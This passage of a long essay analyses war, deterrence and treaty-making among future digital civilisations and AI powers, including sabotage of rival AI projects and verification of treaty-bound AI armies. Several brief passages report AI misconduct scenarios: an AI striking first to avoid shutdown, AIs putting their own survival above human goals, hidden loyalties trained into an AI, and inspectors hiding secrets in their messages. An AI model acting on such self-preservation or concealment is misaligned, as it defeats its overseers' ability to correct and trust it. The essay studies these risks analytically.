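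If technology permanently favoured defence, as MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay, the declining side would have less to fear from falling behind. It could keep its territory even if its rival became much richer, so the rival could dictate terms only over resources that neither side had claimed yet.

### Would retaliation deter a superorganism?

Nuclear powers have avoided all-out war with one another partly because they expect retaliation. Shulman argues that the prospect of retaliation would not deter a superorganism. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other completely in a surprise attack, but the attacker would lose 90 per cent of its population to retaliation. Self-interested individuals would regard a 90 per cent chance of death as a disaster. A superorganism could replace its losses by building new hardware, so its members would regard those losses as "no worse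 than the normal deletion and replacement of everyday affairs".

A population reduced to a tenth has to double about 3.3 times (log<sub>2</sub> 10) to regain its former size. This would take less than seven weeks if it doubled every two weeks, or about three years and four months if it doubled once a year. Either would be a very short time to a group that expected to rule for a million years.

Fearon describes two gunslingers who face a similar problem. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a fair fight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often enforce a bargain by punishing cheaters, but not when the first act of cheating kills the person who would punish it.

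His formula for first strikes applies to Shulman's example. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins everything, worth 1, but suffers losses from retaliation. If self-interested individuals value those losses at 0.9, a first strike is worth only 0.1 to either side, and both do better under any division of the world that gives each more than 0.1. If superorganisms value the losses at 0.1, a first strike is worth 0.9 to each, and no division can give both that much. When the losses are equal for both sides, peace can hold without outside enforcement only if an attacker loses at least half the value of everything at stake to retaliation.

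Much therefore depends on whether a superorganism could easily tolerate such losses. Shulman compares them with everyday deletion, but a group that deletes a worker can run another on the same computer. Retaliation would destroy the computer as well, along with the power stations and factories needed to replace it. Shulman assumes that the winner would rebuild with "the spoils of war". Having destroyed the loser, however, the winner might gain land, raw materials and sunlight but few working machines. Its population would probably not start to double at the normal rate until it had rebuilt its industry.

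A third power would make the attack much riskier. Suppose there are three equal powers, and one destroys another but loses 90 per cent of its own population and industry. The bystander is then ten times as large as the attacker. If both grow at the same rate, the attacker will be back to its original size after 3.3 doublings, but the bystander will still be ten times as large. The bystander could also seize the loser's territory first, or destroy the attacker. Shulman's argument is therefore much stronger for two powers than for three or more.

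The attacker also has to believe that its plan will work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the smallest prize that would justify a nuclear first strike:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Here *π* is the chance of destroying the enemy's weapons before it can use them, *D* is the damage from retaliation if this fails, and *I* is the cost of the attack itself. If *I* is small enough to ignore, the formula gives these results for an attacker that suffers 90 units of damage from retaliation and for one that can rebuild so easily that it counts the same retaliation as only 9:

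| Chance of preventing retaliation | Prize needed if retaliation costs 90 | Prize needed if retaliation costs 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 50% | 90 | 9 |
| 10% | 810 | 81 |

A superorganism would accept worse odds than a human society, but a low enough chance of success would deter it too. The prospect of permanent rule encourages fighting by making the prize much bigger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also argues that nuclear deterrence is a poor model for a race to AGI. A nuclear power that waits can expect to survive and keep what it has, whereas in the paper's model of the race, whoever comes second loses almost everything.

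A defender could also threaten things that a superorganism cared about more than its members' lives, perhaps its chip factories, energy supplies or the saved minds from which it makes copies. If the defender were a superorganism itself, its threats might be more believable than a human government's. A human officer whose country had already been destroyed might see no point in killing millions more people, but a superorganism could staff its missile bases with copies of a mind it had tested for willingness to retaliate.

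The contrast with human societies is also less sharp than Shulman suggests, because ordinary citizens seldom decide whether to start a war. Fearon notes that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while their soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. A dictator in a deep bunker may be no more afraid of losing 90 per cent of the population than a superorganism would be. In his Overcoming Bias reply to Shulman, Hanson doubts that coordination requires shared values. His doubt applies to war as well, since armies of people with very different values have accepted heavy losses under orders.

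### Fighting over whether to create posthumans

Rivals might also fight over whether anyone should build posthuman minds at all. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted such a war in *The Artilect War* (2005). An "artilect" is an artificial intellect vastly more capable than a human. De Garis describes a conflict between "Cosmists", who want to build artilects because they regard this as humanity's highest purpose, and "Terrans", who want to forbid it because they fear artilects might exterminate us. He expects the Terrans to attack while they still have a chance of winning, the Cosmists to prepare for this, and billions of people to die.

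This is a preventive war like the one in the worked example, but the dispute is harder to settle by dividing what is at stake. Two countries can share territory or money, while a single artilect might bring about everything the Terrans fear. Fearon doubts that such all-or-nothing disputes often cause wars, because rivals can usually offer each other something else in return. Powell goes further and argues that they are really commitment problems. If the Terrans and Cosmists each had an even chance of winning a war but would each lose 0.2 by fighting it, they could toss a coin instead. The toss would be worth 0.5 to each side, compared with 0.3 for the war. But Cosmists who lost the toss might carry on in secret, and Terrans who lost might attack anyway.

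The rivalry Shulman expects between countries that allow superorganisms and countries that ban them could also turn violent. The faster-growing side might disarm the other or spread its values by force, so a government that kept its ban might attack early. It would attack to avoid falling behind and, unlike de Garis's Terrans, might have no objection to posthumans as such.

These two motives call for different deals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a state might sabotage a rival's AI because it feared that the rival would gain a strategic advantage or that the AI would have the wrong goals. A rising power can try to ease the first fear by offering a share of the benefits. That offer would be no use to people who expected the AI to kill everyone, but the rising power would not want that outcome either, so convincing evidence of the danger might persuade it to stop.

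The AI itself could become a party to the conflict. Rendall and colleagues describe a security dilemma in which humans fear that an AI will gain the upper hand, and the AI expects them to shut it down. Each side might then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate.

De Garis's two camps, the Cosmists and the Terrans, are more plausible as political movements than as armies. They would live in the same cities and serve in the same governments, and neither would control a country's weapons unless it first won power there. The conflict would look more like his prediction if one camp took over the government of a major power and the other took over the government of that power's rival.

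### Threatening to sabotage rival AI projects

In 2025, this kind of reasoning entered the debate about relations between the United States and China. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that neither country would let the other build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. It proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) summarises the central claim as a prediction that capable states would threaten to sabotage any AI project that seemed an imminent danger to their survival. If everyone expected this, nobody would try to race ahead.

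A state that turned to sabotage might begin by secretly spoiling a rival's training runs or tampering with its models, go on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. In the worked example, sabotage would be much more attractive than war if it involved only a small loss for the declining side. If a cyberattack meant a loss of 0.02 for that side and preserved an even balance of power, it would be worth 0.48 to that side, compared with 0.3 for fighting. The rising side might not start its project if it knew it would be sabotaged.

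*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that such a system would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and sabotage it. Critics doubt both conditions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals would find it harder to observe each other's progress than supporters of MAIM admit. A state might therefore miss an important advance and act too late, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack for no reason.

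*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the think tank RAND, examines the proposal in detail. A follow-up essay by one of them, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says the basic threat "just isn't credible" because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, and the situation would become dangerously unstable.

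This objection is serious because AI might improve computer security. MAIM would then work best while AI was still too weak to be decisive, and would start to fail as AI became more dangerous. But sabotage that only delayed a project could still be useful if it gave the two sides time to negotiate.

Another RAND proposal takes almost the opposite approach. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) suggests deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. The worked example supports part of this reasoning. If the present is 5 per cent of the total, the rising side can offer 0.05. A declining side whose chance of success was below 0.25 would get less than this by fighting, so it would have no reason to attack. But resilience would keep the peace by taking away that side's last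 chance to avoid its rival's permanent rule. It would probably object strongly while the defences were being built, and might attack before they were ready.

Researchers disagree widely about how likely a preventive attack is. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and a RAND paper by Burdette and colleagues at the low end. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. Fearon himself argued in a 2025 essay that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against an extremely capable AI. If he is right, AI alone would not let anyone disarm a nuclear rival, and the drop from 0.5 to 0.1 in the worked example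 might never happen.

But rivals could still act on a mistaken fear. Rendall and colleagues point out that states might be quick to shoot in a crisis even if nobody could disarm them. They also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where China and the United States might come into conflict anyway.

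### What past power shifts suggest

Some historical evidence supports the idea that declining powers start wars. Fearon cites the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. German leaders were willing to risk war in 1914 partly because they feared Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise not to use its future strength to undermine Germany's ally Austria-Hungary, but nobody would have believed it.

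Even this case is weaker evidence than it appears. Germany seems to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, so Fearon concludes that fear of decline made German leaders more willing to gamble but did not cause the war by itself. He also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who thinks preventive motives are rarely enough to start a war.

States also sometimes let a rival grow stronger without attacking it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. This precedent is encouraging for AI because American leaders could foresee the shift in power and knew how much it would matter.

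In past shifts of power, unlike the one in the worked example, no winner could expect to rule for ever. Germany lost the First World War and was a great power again 20 years later. If losing had been permanent, leaders might have fought in cases where they chose to wait. But most of the wars in Taylor's period took place before anyone could destroy an enemy's cities within an hour, so the historical record may overstate how willing nuclear powers would be to attack. Nobody knows which of these differences matters more.

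Simulations have not settled the question either. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put AI models in charge of countries in imaginary nuclear crises. In every game that involved a shift in power, the models reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. This is weak evidence of what human leaders would do. At least one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, which strongly encouraged that answer, and the models may have learned the theory from the books and articles used to train them.

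Even rivals of stable and equal strength might prefer war, because guarding against each other forever would be expensive. Powell quotes a letter that President Eisenhower wrote in 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force. Eisenhower believed that the United States could deter an attack, but he worried that the endless cost would drive the country to war or dictatorship. He wondered whether Americans might have a duty to future generations to start the war when the timing best suited the United States.

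In Powell's model of this choice, at least one side prefers war if fighting would destroy less than the two sides would otherwise spend on defence. Eisenhower did not start a war, and the United States proved able to afford deterrence for decades. Digital civilisations that expected to last for millions of years would have more reason to fight. They might rebuild within decades of a war, but if each spent a tenth of its income on weapons indefinitely, they would lose a tenth of everything they ever produced.

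## Could rivals bind themselves to a lasting peace?

Rivals who could trust a treaty would not have to pay for deterrence indefinitely or go to war to avoid that cost. The technology that could keep a regime loyal to its founders' aims could also produce soldiers that refuse to break a particular promise. Shulman proposes that inspectors from both sides jointly monitor both territories, and MacAskill proposes that each side's AI army obey a common treaty. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly build an AI to enforce a compromise between their values.

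Patell and Guest argue that only a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes a later attack impossible, would completely reassure a rival. Expensive displays of goodwill would prove little, since a government that secretly planned conquest would pay for them too. A government could place assets in escrow and lose them if it attacked, but they would have to be worth more to it than everything it could conquer.

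### Inspectors who forget what they saw

Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own superorganism. They want to ban a dangerous technology, but neither wants the other's agents to search its territory. He proposes a team that includes copies from both sides. The team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering, and all could check the same sensor feeds. The team would observe and test every citizen for violations. Each member would have its own way of alerting the world, so one side's copies could not silence the other's.

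Such a team would also learn military secrets, so Shulman would allow it to send only short, public messages. He would also regularly return its members to an earlier saved state so that they would not retain those secrets. States could use what the inspectors had learned only to punish a violation.

An inspector's messages have to be short because a secret can take up very little space. In a country of ten million square kilometres, 24 yes-or-no signals are enough to identify any one square kilometre, since 2<sup>24</sup> is about 17 million. An inspector could easily hide those signals in the wording of a paragraph. If it could report only "violation" or "no violation" once a week, the same secret would take 24 weeks to send, and everyone would see the false alarms used to send it.

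Each state would have to verify that the computer was really running the published program, that its own inspectors were unaltered copies, that the sensors showed what was really there, and that the resets took place. The machine would be on the inspected country's soil, so tampering would be a serious danger. *Conditional Recall* (2025) describes a similar problem with schemes in which programs read each other's code before they interact, if the code is too opaque to inspect fully or somebody can change it afterwards. The states could reduce the risk of tampering by building the computers together and periodically dismantling a random sample.

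If the host fooled the sensors, honest inspectors would report no violations until the forbidden weapon was ready. A state could also abuse the exception for punishment by having its inspectors invent a violation in order to learn where its rival kept its missiles. Shulman lets every inspector raise an alarm but does not say who would decide whether a violation had occurred. A second team of fresh copies could investigate before anyone released the secrets, though a real violator might use the delay to finish its weapon.

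### Armies that obey a treaty

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill proposes that two countries build all their military and police AIs and robots to obey a treaty between them. An AI trained to understand the treaty could settle disputes about its meaning. If a government ordered its army to break the treaty, the army would refuse. MacAskill thinks this would be possible in principle if researchers learned to read an AI's goals from its neural weights. Even countries that did not want a permanent treaty might want a shorter one, to avoid the waste of war and economic conflict.

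The two countries would have a great deal to verify. Patell and Guest discuss guarantees that American AI would never help to destroy another country, and most of the difficulties they describe would also apply to MacAskill's treaty:

- **Known systems.** Inspectors would have to confirm that each one would obey the treaty, even if its operators ordered it not to. A thorough inspection might also reveal how to build better AI.
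- **Hidden systems.** Inspectors would have to rule out secret data centres, perhaps by tracking large amounts of computing power across the whole country.
- **Later changes.** Anyone with access to a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests, so one inspection would not be enough.
- **New inventions.** A law-abiding AI might do harmless-looking research that humans could later use to make weapons.
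- **Successors.** AI systems increasingly help to build the next generation, so each would have to pass the guarantee on.

Even a small risk of failure would add up over many generations. If each new system had a 99 per cent chance of inheriting the guarantee, the guarantee would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 generations. Patell and Guest also warn that a guarantee nobody could remove would make it harder to correct an AI that turned out to have the wrong goals. The same technique could make malicious principles permanent.

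Imperfect verification could still prevent a war. In the earlier example of a shift in power, the declining side could get 0.3 of everything by fighting. Suppose a treaty promised it 0.5, and it expected to get nothing if the treaty failed. It would do better to sign as long as it thought the treaty had at least a 60 per cent chance of working. If the treaty promised only 0.4, the declining side would need to be 75 per cent sure. A rising power could therefore make up for some doubt by offering a larger share.

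The tools for verification would have to arrive before one side became dominant. Otherwise the other side would have nothing left to bargain with, and a side that expected this might attack first. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that one such technology, chips that enforce limits on what an AI can do, might take several years to develop. But a temporary guarantee could be enough if the weaker country expected to catch up later.

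Rivals could also begin with limits that are easier to check. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that the United States could pledge to build only a certain number of power stations each year, and that China could then do the same. Each could see what the other was building and stop cooperating if the other cheated. This works only while progress depends on visible construction, and it would not stop a country from secretly improving its software.

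### One AI for both sides

*AGI and Lock-in* suggests that if groups with different values could agree on goals that represented all of them, they could design an AI together and give it enough military power to enforce the compromise. Finnveden and colleagues call this speculative, but think the ability to build AI with any chosen goals could solve commitment problems.

Under MacAskill's treaty, each country would keep its own army. A joint AI would instead have forces that could defeat either party, so the parties could concentrate on checking one design and making sure nobody was secretly building a rival force. They would need to be certain that neither had trained a hidden loyalty into the AI, and that the AI would interpret the compromise correctly in situations they had not foreseen. A hidden loyalty would give one party control of everything, while an unintentional error could ruin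 both, and neither would have an army left to correct it.

The parties could limit this risk by handing over their weapons in small, equal steps and testing the AI after each one. At first, either party could still withdraw. Once the AI was stronger than both combined, any flaw they had missed would be permanent unless the AI let them fix it.

They would also have to word the compromise carefully. Suppose each group wants as many galaxies as possible for its own purposes, and they tell the AI to maximise their combined satisfaction. If it counts each galaxy as worth 1 to the first group and 1.01 to the second, it will give every galaxy to the second. To avoid this, groups like these would have to write fixed shares into the AI's goals. If each additional galaxy mattered less to a group than the one before, the same instruction would produce an almost equal division.

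### When is a share better than a gamble?

MacAskill argues that the United States should want to share power after building superintelligence, because "80% of a very large pie" is much better than an 80% chance of all of it. If the United States could credibly promise to share, he thinks China might even let it develop superintelligence alone. But whether a guaranteed share is better depends on how much a group gains from having more.

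Suppose two groups compete for 100 galaxies and war does no damage. For a group with diminishing returns, let *g* galaxies be worth √*g*, so that four times as many are only twice as good. An even chance of winning all 100 is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5, the same as having 25 for certain. A group that values every galaxy equally would want at least 50 to give up the same gamble. If the chance of winning is *p*, the least a group would accept instead of fighting is 100*p*<sup>2</sup> galaxies if it has diminishing returns and 100*p* if it values every galaxy equally.

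| Each side's chance of winning | Minimum shares with diminishing returns | Galaxies left to bargain over | Minimum shares if every galaxy counts equally | Galaxies left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 25 and 25 | 50 | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| 80% and 20% | 64 and 4 | 32 | 80 and 20 | 0 |
| 90% and 10% | 81 and 1 | 18 | 90 and 10 | 0 |

MacAskill's comparison therefore holds for groups that value each additional galaxy less than the last. A group that values every galaxy equally would be indifferent between a guaranteed 80 galaxies and an 80 per cent chance of 100.

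Groups of the second kind could still prefer peace, because war destroys things. If it ruined 10 of the 100 galaxies, every minimum in the table would fall by a tenth, and groups that valued all galaxies equally would have 10 to bargain over. But if both sides were slightly overconfident and thought they had a 60 per cent chance of winning, each would demand at least 54 galaxies, and no division could satisfy both. Equally overconfident groups with diminishing returns would each accept about 32, so they could still agree easily.

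It would be even harder to satisfy groups that valued each additional galaxy more than the last, perhaps because they wanted to outdo each other. If *g* galaxies were worth *g*<sup>2</sup>, each group would need a guarantee of about 71 galaxies to give up an even chance of getting 100.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, gives a reason to expect more groups that value each extra galaxy as much as the last. Very rich people soon satisfy most of their wants and spend the rest of their money on whatever they never get enough of. This might be a moral cause, but it could also be blissful copies of themselves, shrines in their honour, or galaxies to collect. Rivals might therefore find it easier to agree before they become very rich.

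Differences in taste can also help. If most people want a pleasant, familiar society and a minority wants as much happiness as possible in the universe, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups might also trade because one was more patient than the other, or more willing to risk a trip to a distant galaxy that aliens might already have settled.

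The same resources can sometimes serve two sets of values. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create minds that are both blissful and wise. If each group considered such minds 80 per cent as good as its ideal, both would prefer filling the universe with them to splitting it in half. But groups with similar values may have less to offer each other. Two religions that both want endless worship, each of its own god, may gain less from a compromise with each other than either would from a deal with environmentalists.

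Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013) argues that rivals with different values can often expect more from compromise than from a winner-take-all fight. It recommends strengthening the habits and institutions that make compromise easier, such as tolerance, democracy and trade. These might help even if nobody ever builds an AI that enforces treaties.

### Why negotiations could still fail

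Even if rivals could enforce any agreement perfectly, they might fail to reach one. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, show that even when states can write and enforce any contract, the best bargaining strategy may involve deliberately risking war. If the sides have different information about the balance of power, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace.

For example, a group dividing 100 galaxies with a rival may not know whether the rival could get the equivalent of 30 by fighting or only 10. If the group offers 30, the rival will certainly accept, and the group keeps 70. If it offers 10, a weak rival will accept and the group keeps 90, but a strong rival will fight, and the war will leave the group with the equivalent of 30. If the group thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the rival is weak, the low offer is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 on average. This is more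 than 70, so the group will make the low offer and accept a one in five risk of war. Joint inspectors could help if the treaty let them report each side's total strength without saying where the weapons were.

The ability to make binding promises would also make threats more believable. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gave her some of his resources. In a digital civilisation, she might threaten to create minds that suffer. Even a few such threats could do enormous harm if she carried them out. If the suffering in one galaxy outweighed the good in 20 others, then in a civilisation of 100 galaxies, five galaxies of suffering would outweigh the good in the other 95.

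People with good values may be less willing to make threats, so they could lose much of what they own to those who make them. A law against extortion would be an obvious remedy, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that all parties would agree to one or that it would last. They note that little public writing exists on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them.

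One proposed defence is a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from things that matter. If a rival might threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business, Bob can make his AI agent care just as much about preventing the rival from burning $100. The rival can then threaten to burn money instead. Bob's agent may still give in, but if it refuses and the rival carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing.

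*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tested surrogate goals in language models using 101 scenarios. Each had an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money, and the test was whether a model responded to both in the same way. Telling the model about its surrogate goal worked much less well than training it on examples. A three-step method worked about as well as training and had the fewest side effects. The model decided whether a scenario contained a threat to burn money, rewrote any such threat as an ordinary one, and then answered the rewritten scenario with no memory of the first two steps. This kept it from dismissing the threat on the grounds that burning money is harmless.

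The experiments are only a first step, since the models just had to choose whether to give in, and the training used GPT-3.5, which is old and weak by 2026 standards. Oesterheld and colleagues also point out that the rival must believe the agent really cares about the surrogate goal, which brings back the problem of verification. Because the agent cares equally about both threats, the rival has no reason to choose the harmless one, so they suggest making the agent slightly less willing to give in to ordinary threats.

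Early commitments could cause a war that neither side wanted. If one group binds itself to fight unless it gets 60 of the 100 galaxies, its rival must choose between 40 galaxies and a war, and will probably take the 40. Each group therefore has a reason to commit first. If both demand 60 at once, their demands add up to 120, and both are bound to fight. Game theorists call this Chicken, after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and one can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel.

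Openness has mixed effects on such a race. A country that monitors its rival closely may discover a doomsday weapon before it is finished. But openness also gives each side more reason to make a commitment, because a commitment only puts pressure on a rival who can see it. The groups could instead commit to a fair procedure for dividing the galaxies and work out each group's share later. They might still disagree about what was fair, since one might want to divide the galaxies by population and the other by military strength.

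### Who is left out of the deal?

A treaty between the two strongest powers could last for millions of years and still be terrible for everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill stress that the result of any negotiation depends on how much power each party has and on what would happen if they failed to agree. Voting would not necessarily protect the weak, because a majority could ban things it cared little about but a minority valued highly. If only a few people took part, many moral views would go unrepresented.

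Third parties might also endanger the treaty. A country that expected two larger ones to combine their armies and divide the universe between them would have a reason to attack before they finished. Including it in the treaty might require few resources, because a small fraction of the total could give people with some views nearly everything they want.

Minds with no power would depend on others to bargain for them. If most people were indifferent to the welfare of digital workers, a minority who cared could offer something in return for better treatment. They would not have to offer much if good conditions took few resources to provide, but they would need to have something the others wanted.

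### Treaties with an expiry date

Early negotiators might also bind their descendants to a serious mistake. In his essay on improving the future, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions expire after a fixed period unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". MacAskill thinks temporary rules especially suit questions that nobody yet knows how to answer, such as what rights AIs should have and who should own resources in space.

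His example of a successful temporary agreement is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began under interim agreements, and talks on permanent agreements started five years later. The permanent agreements came into force four years after that. Other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were not final.

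Digital minds would complicate the choice of period. If they thought 1,000 times as fast as humans, 20 calendar years would feel to them like 20,000. MacAskill therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation.

A temporary peace treaty has a more serious drawback, because the commitment problem returns when it expires. Suppose two equally strong countries sign a 20-year treaty, and one economy doubles every 12 months while the other doubles every 13. By the end, the faster-growing country will have an economy almost three times as large as the other's and could demand much better terms. The slower country might foresee this and attack early, or refuse to sign at all. Intelsat's members did not face this danger, since none risked being conquered when the interim agreements ended. Rivals could avoid it by making only the ban on conquest permanent and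 letting the rest expire.

Even temporary arrangements might become permanent. Finnveden and colleagues point out that groups reluctant to settle their values could first make society stable in other ways, then spend hundreds of years becoming surer of what they wanted. But whoever ran the interim institutions could use that time to make sure nobody ever replaced them.

### Yamakawa's society without rivals

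Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, proposes preventing conflict by designing a society of "digital life forms" around a common goal. These are digital minds that can sustain themselves in the physical world without human help. He argues that life on Earth is violent because organisms multiply exponentially and each looks after itself. Once such organisms have sufficiently powerful technology, their conflicts could destroy everything. A digital society could instead design and activate individuals only when it needed them.

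The common goal would be the survival of the society. Each individual would work out goals to suit its own situation, check that they served the common goal, and share them with the others. Individuals would also monitor one another's goals and mediate when they conflicted. Anyone convinced that everybody else's goals were acceptable would have no reason to arm against the others, so the security dilemma would disappear.

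Yamakawa thinks two other features of digital life would help. Fast, reliable communication would make misunderstandings less likely, even between very different minds. Individuals could also become dormant and restart later from saved data, so they would not have to compete constantly to survive. Most would be dormant at any time, while a few stayed active to manage goals, look after stored data and do research.

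This might keep the peace among minds that already shared a goal, but rivals do not start with one. Two civilisations could both want digital life to survive and still fight over which of them should control it. Fast communication can carry lies as easily as the truth. Dormancy is safe only for those who can trust others to wake them, because whoever controlled the process could silence opponents forever without killing them.

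Yamakawa also expects advanced AIs to increasingly ignore the goals humans give them and to care more about their own survival. If he is right, members of his society might likewise ignore the common goal, and the others would have to notice and stop them. A group that left the system and copied itself without limit could soon outnumber those that showed restraint. The society would therefore need enough force to prevent anyone from leaving, or it would have to compete with those who did.

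## What would unlimited competition select for?

If no group wins and no settlement holds, rivals go on competing, and those that grow fastest gradually take over. Even a small advantage is enough if it lasts. Suppose two lineages of digital minds start out equal, and one grows 1 per cent more than the other in each period. It would outnumber its rival 2.7 to one after 100 periods and about 21,000 to one after 1,000 (1.01<sup>1,000</sup>). If each period lasted two weeks, 1,000 periods would take about 38 years.

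A lineage may grow more slowly simply because it spends a little of its income on music and holidays. Minds that enjoy these things will then become a very small share of all minds, even if their lineage never loses a war or shrinks.

### How competition could remove consciousness and play

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two possible outcomes of unlimited competition. In one, engineers learn to separate the parts of an emulation's mind, such as its skill with numbers or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Firms then sell arithmetic by the second, and an emulation that does its own arithmetic is wasting money. Emulations buy more and more of their thinking from others, eventually including decisions about their own lives. Those that insist on doing all their own thinking slowly lose out to more efficient rivals.

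The resulting economy might contain structures far more intricate and intelligent than anything today but no conscious beings, in which case its wealth would benefit no one. Bostrom compares these structures to corporations and states, which most people do not believe can feel pleasure or pain.

This might not happen if the most efficient combination of skills were about the size of a human mind. For example, a mathematics module might work well only with a language module tailored to it. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect the best size to be human, because human minds suit the limits of human neurons, whereas digital minds could copy their parts at will and send much more information between them.

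In his other scenario, the workers remain conscious but lose almost everything that makes life enjoyable. Humans like jokes, games, dancing and friendship because these helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In a digital economy, the fittest mind might do nothing but dull, repetitive work.

Competition has not done this to humans so far, partly because our desires evolved in conditions that no longer exist. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank he could, but few men want that. Children also take many years to grow up, so in rich countries the economy has been able to grow faster than the population. Digital minds would not need years to mature, and those that most wanted to copy themselves would soon be the most common.

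Bostrom also doubts that art and play would survive as a way of showing off, like a peacock's tail, which only a healthy bird can grow. Many such displays exist to attract mates, and digital minds would not need mates. An auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities, using far fewer resources than a display would. Some displays are also worthless in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest, for instance, competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

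Bostrom argues only that nobody has good grounds to be confident that evolution will keep producing things we value; he does not predict whether it will. A government could tax the purchase of mental skills and subsidise minds that still enjoyed themselves, but it would then fall behind governments that did not. It might foresee this and drop the subsidy before losing any ground. Bostrom therefore thinks only a singleton could control evolution.

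Minds that enjoy themselves might keep what they already own if someone enforces property rights. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because their more efficient rivals would take nearly everything that nobody owned yet.

### Hanson's race to the frontier

Almost everything in the universe is unclaimed. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) used economics to work out who would claim it. He wanted to know whether colonists could have passed through our part of the galaxy long ago and left it looking as empty as it does.

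In his model, colonists travel in "seeds", small craft that fly from one "oasis", such as a star, to another. A seed that arrives safely builds an economy from local materials and then launches more seeds. Whoever reaches an oasis first keeps it.

Suppose every colony at the frontier spends a tenth of its resources on comfort, except one that spends everything on seeds. That colony can launch earlier or build faster craft, so its descendants reach the next stars first. After enough generations, they are the only colonists at the frontier. The same happens whenever a colony finds another way to save time. Eventually, everyone at the frontier moves at the highest average speed that colonists can sustain.

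Hanson concludes from this that, on average, only one of the seeds launched from a frontier oasis survives to found a new colony. If two survived, colonists could launch sooner, with fewer seeds, and still replace themselves. Some would do so and pull ahead, and this would continue until the average fell to one.

Frontier colonists would also pay far more for tougher seeds. If the risk of destruction is the same for every light year, halving that risk changes the chance of surviving a trip to its square root. A seed with a one in a trillion chance of arriving would then have a one in a million chance, so a colony could pay up to a million times as much for it.

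Most colonists would eventually fall behind the frontier. If they still had their ancestors' values, they would use whatever they could to catch up and would build nothing to last. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. Resources that take a long time to exploit, such as most of a star's mass, might remain untouched.

The argument needs several assumptions:

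- **Variety.** Some colonists must value speed above everything else, or their values must change enough over time for such colonists to appear.
- **Independence.** Each colony must be free to follow its own strategy.
- **No property rights in unclaimed stars.** In an email of March 1998, Hanson explained that the cost of catching colonists who had slipped ahead would rise roughly exponentially with the size of their lead.
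- **Enough time.** The race must last for many generations before the colonists meet anyone coming the other way.
- **Settled technology.** Everyone must have much the same technology, and it must no longer be improving.

In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that a similar set of assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. He thought a strong central government might prevent the race if it acted while the economy near Earth was still growing quickly, because it could send richer and more advanced forces after anyone who left early. He thought nobody could bring the colonists back once that growth had slowed and enough varied colonists had escaped.

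The 2008 version is also less bleak about what happens behind the frontier. A colony that launches its seeds may leave a few machines and minds at home with almost no loss of speed. These could stop racing and develop the oasis however they liked. Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed oasis could defend itself with few resources, so they would probably keep it. The character of most settled space would then depend on what the leading colonists had let these few do, and selection for speed would have little influence on that.

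### Shulman's reply: race first, enjoy it later

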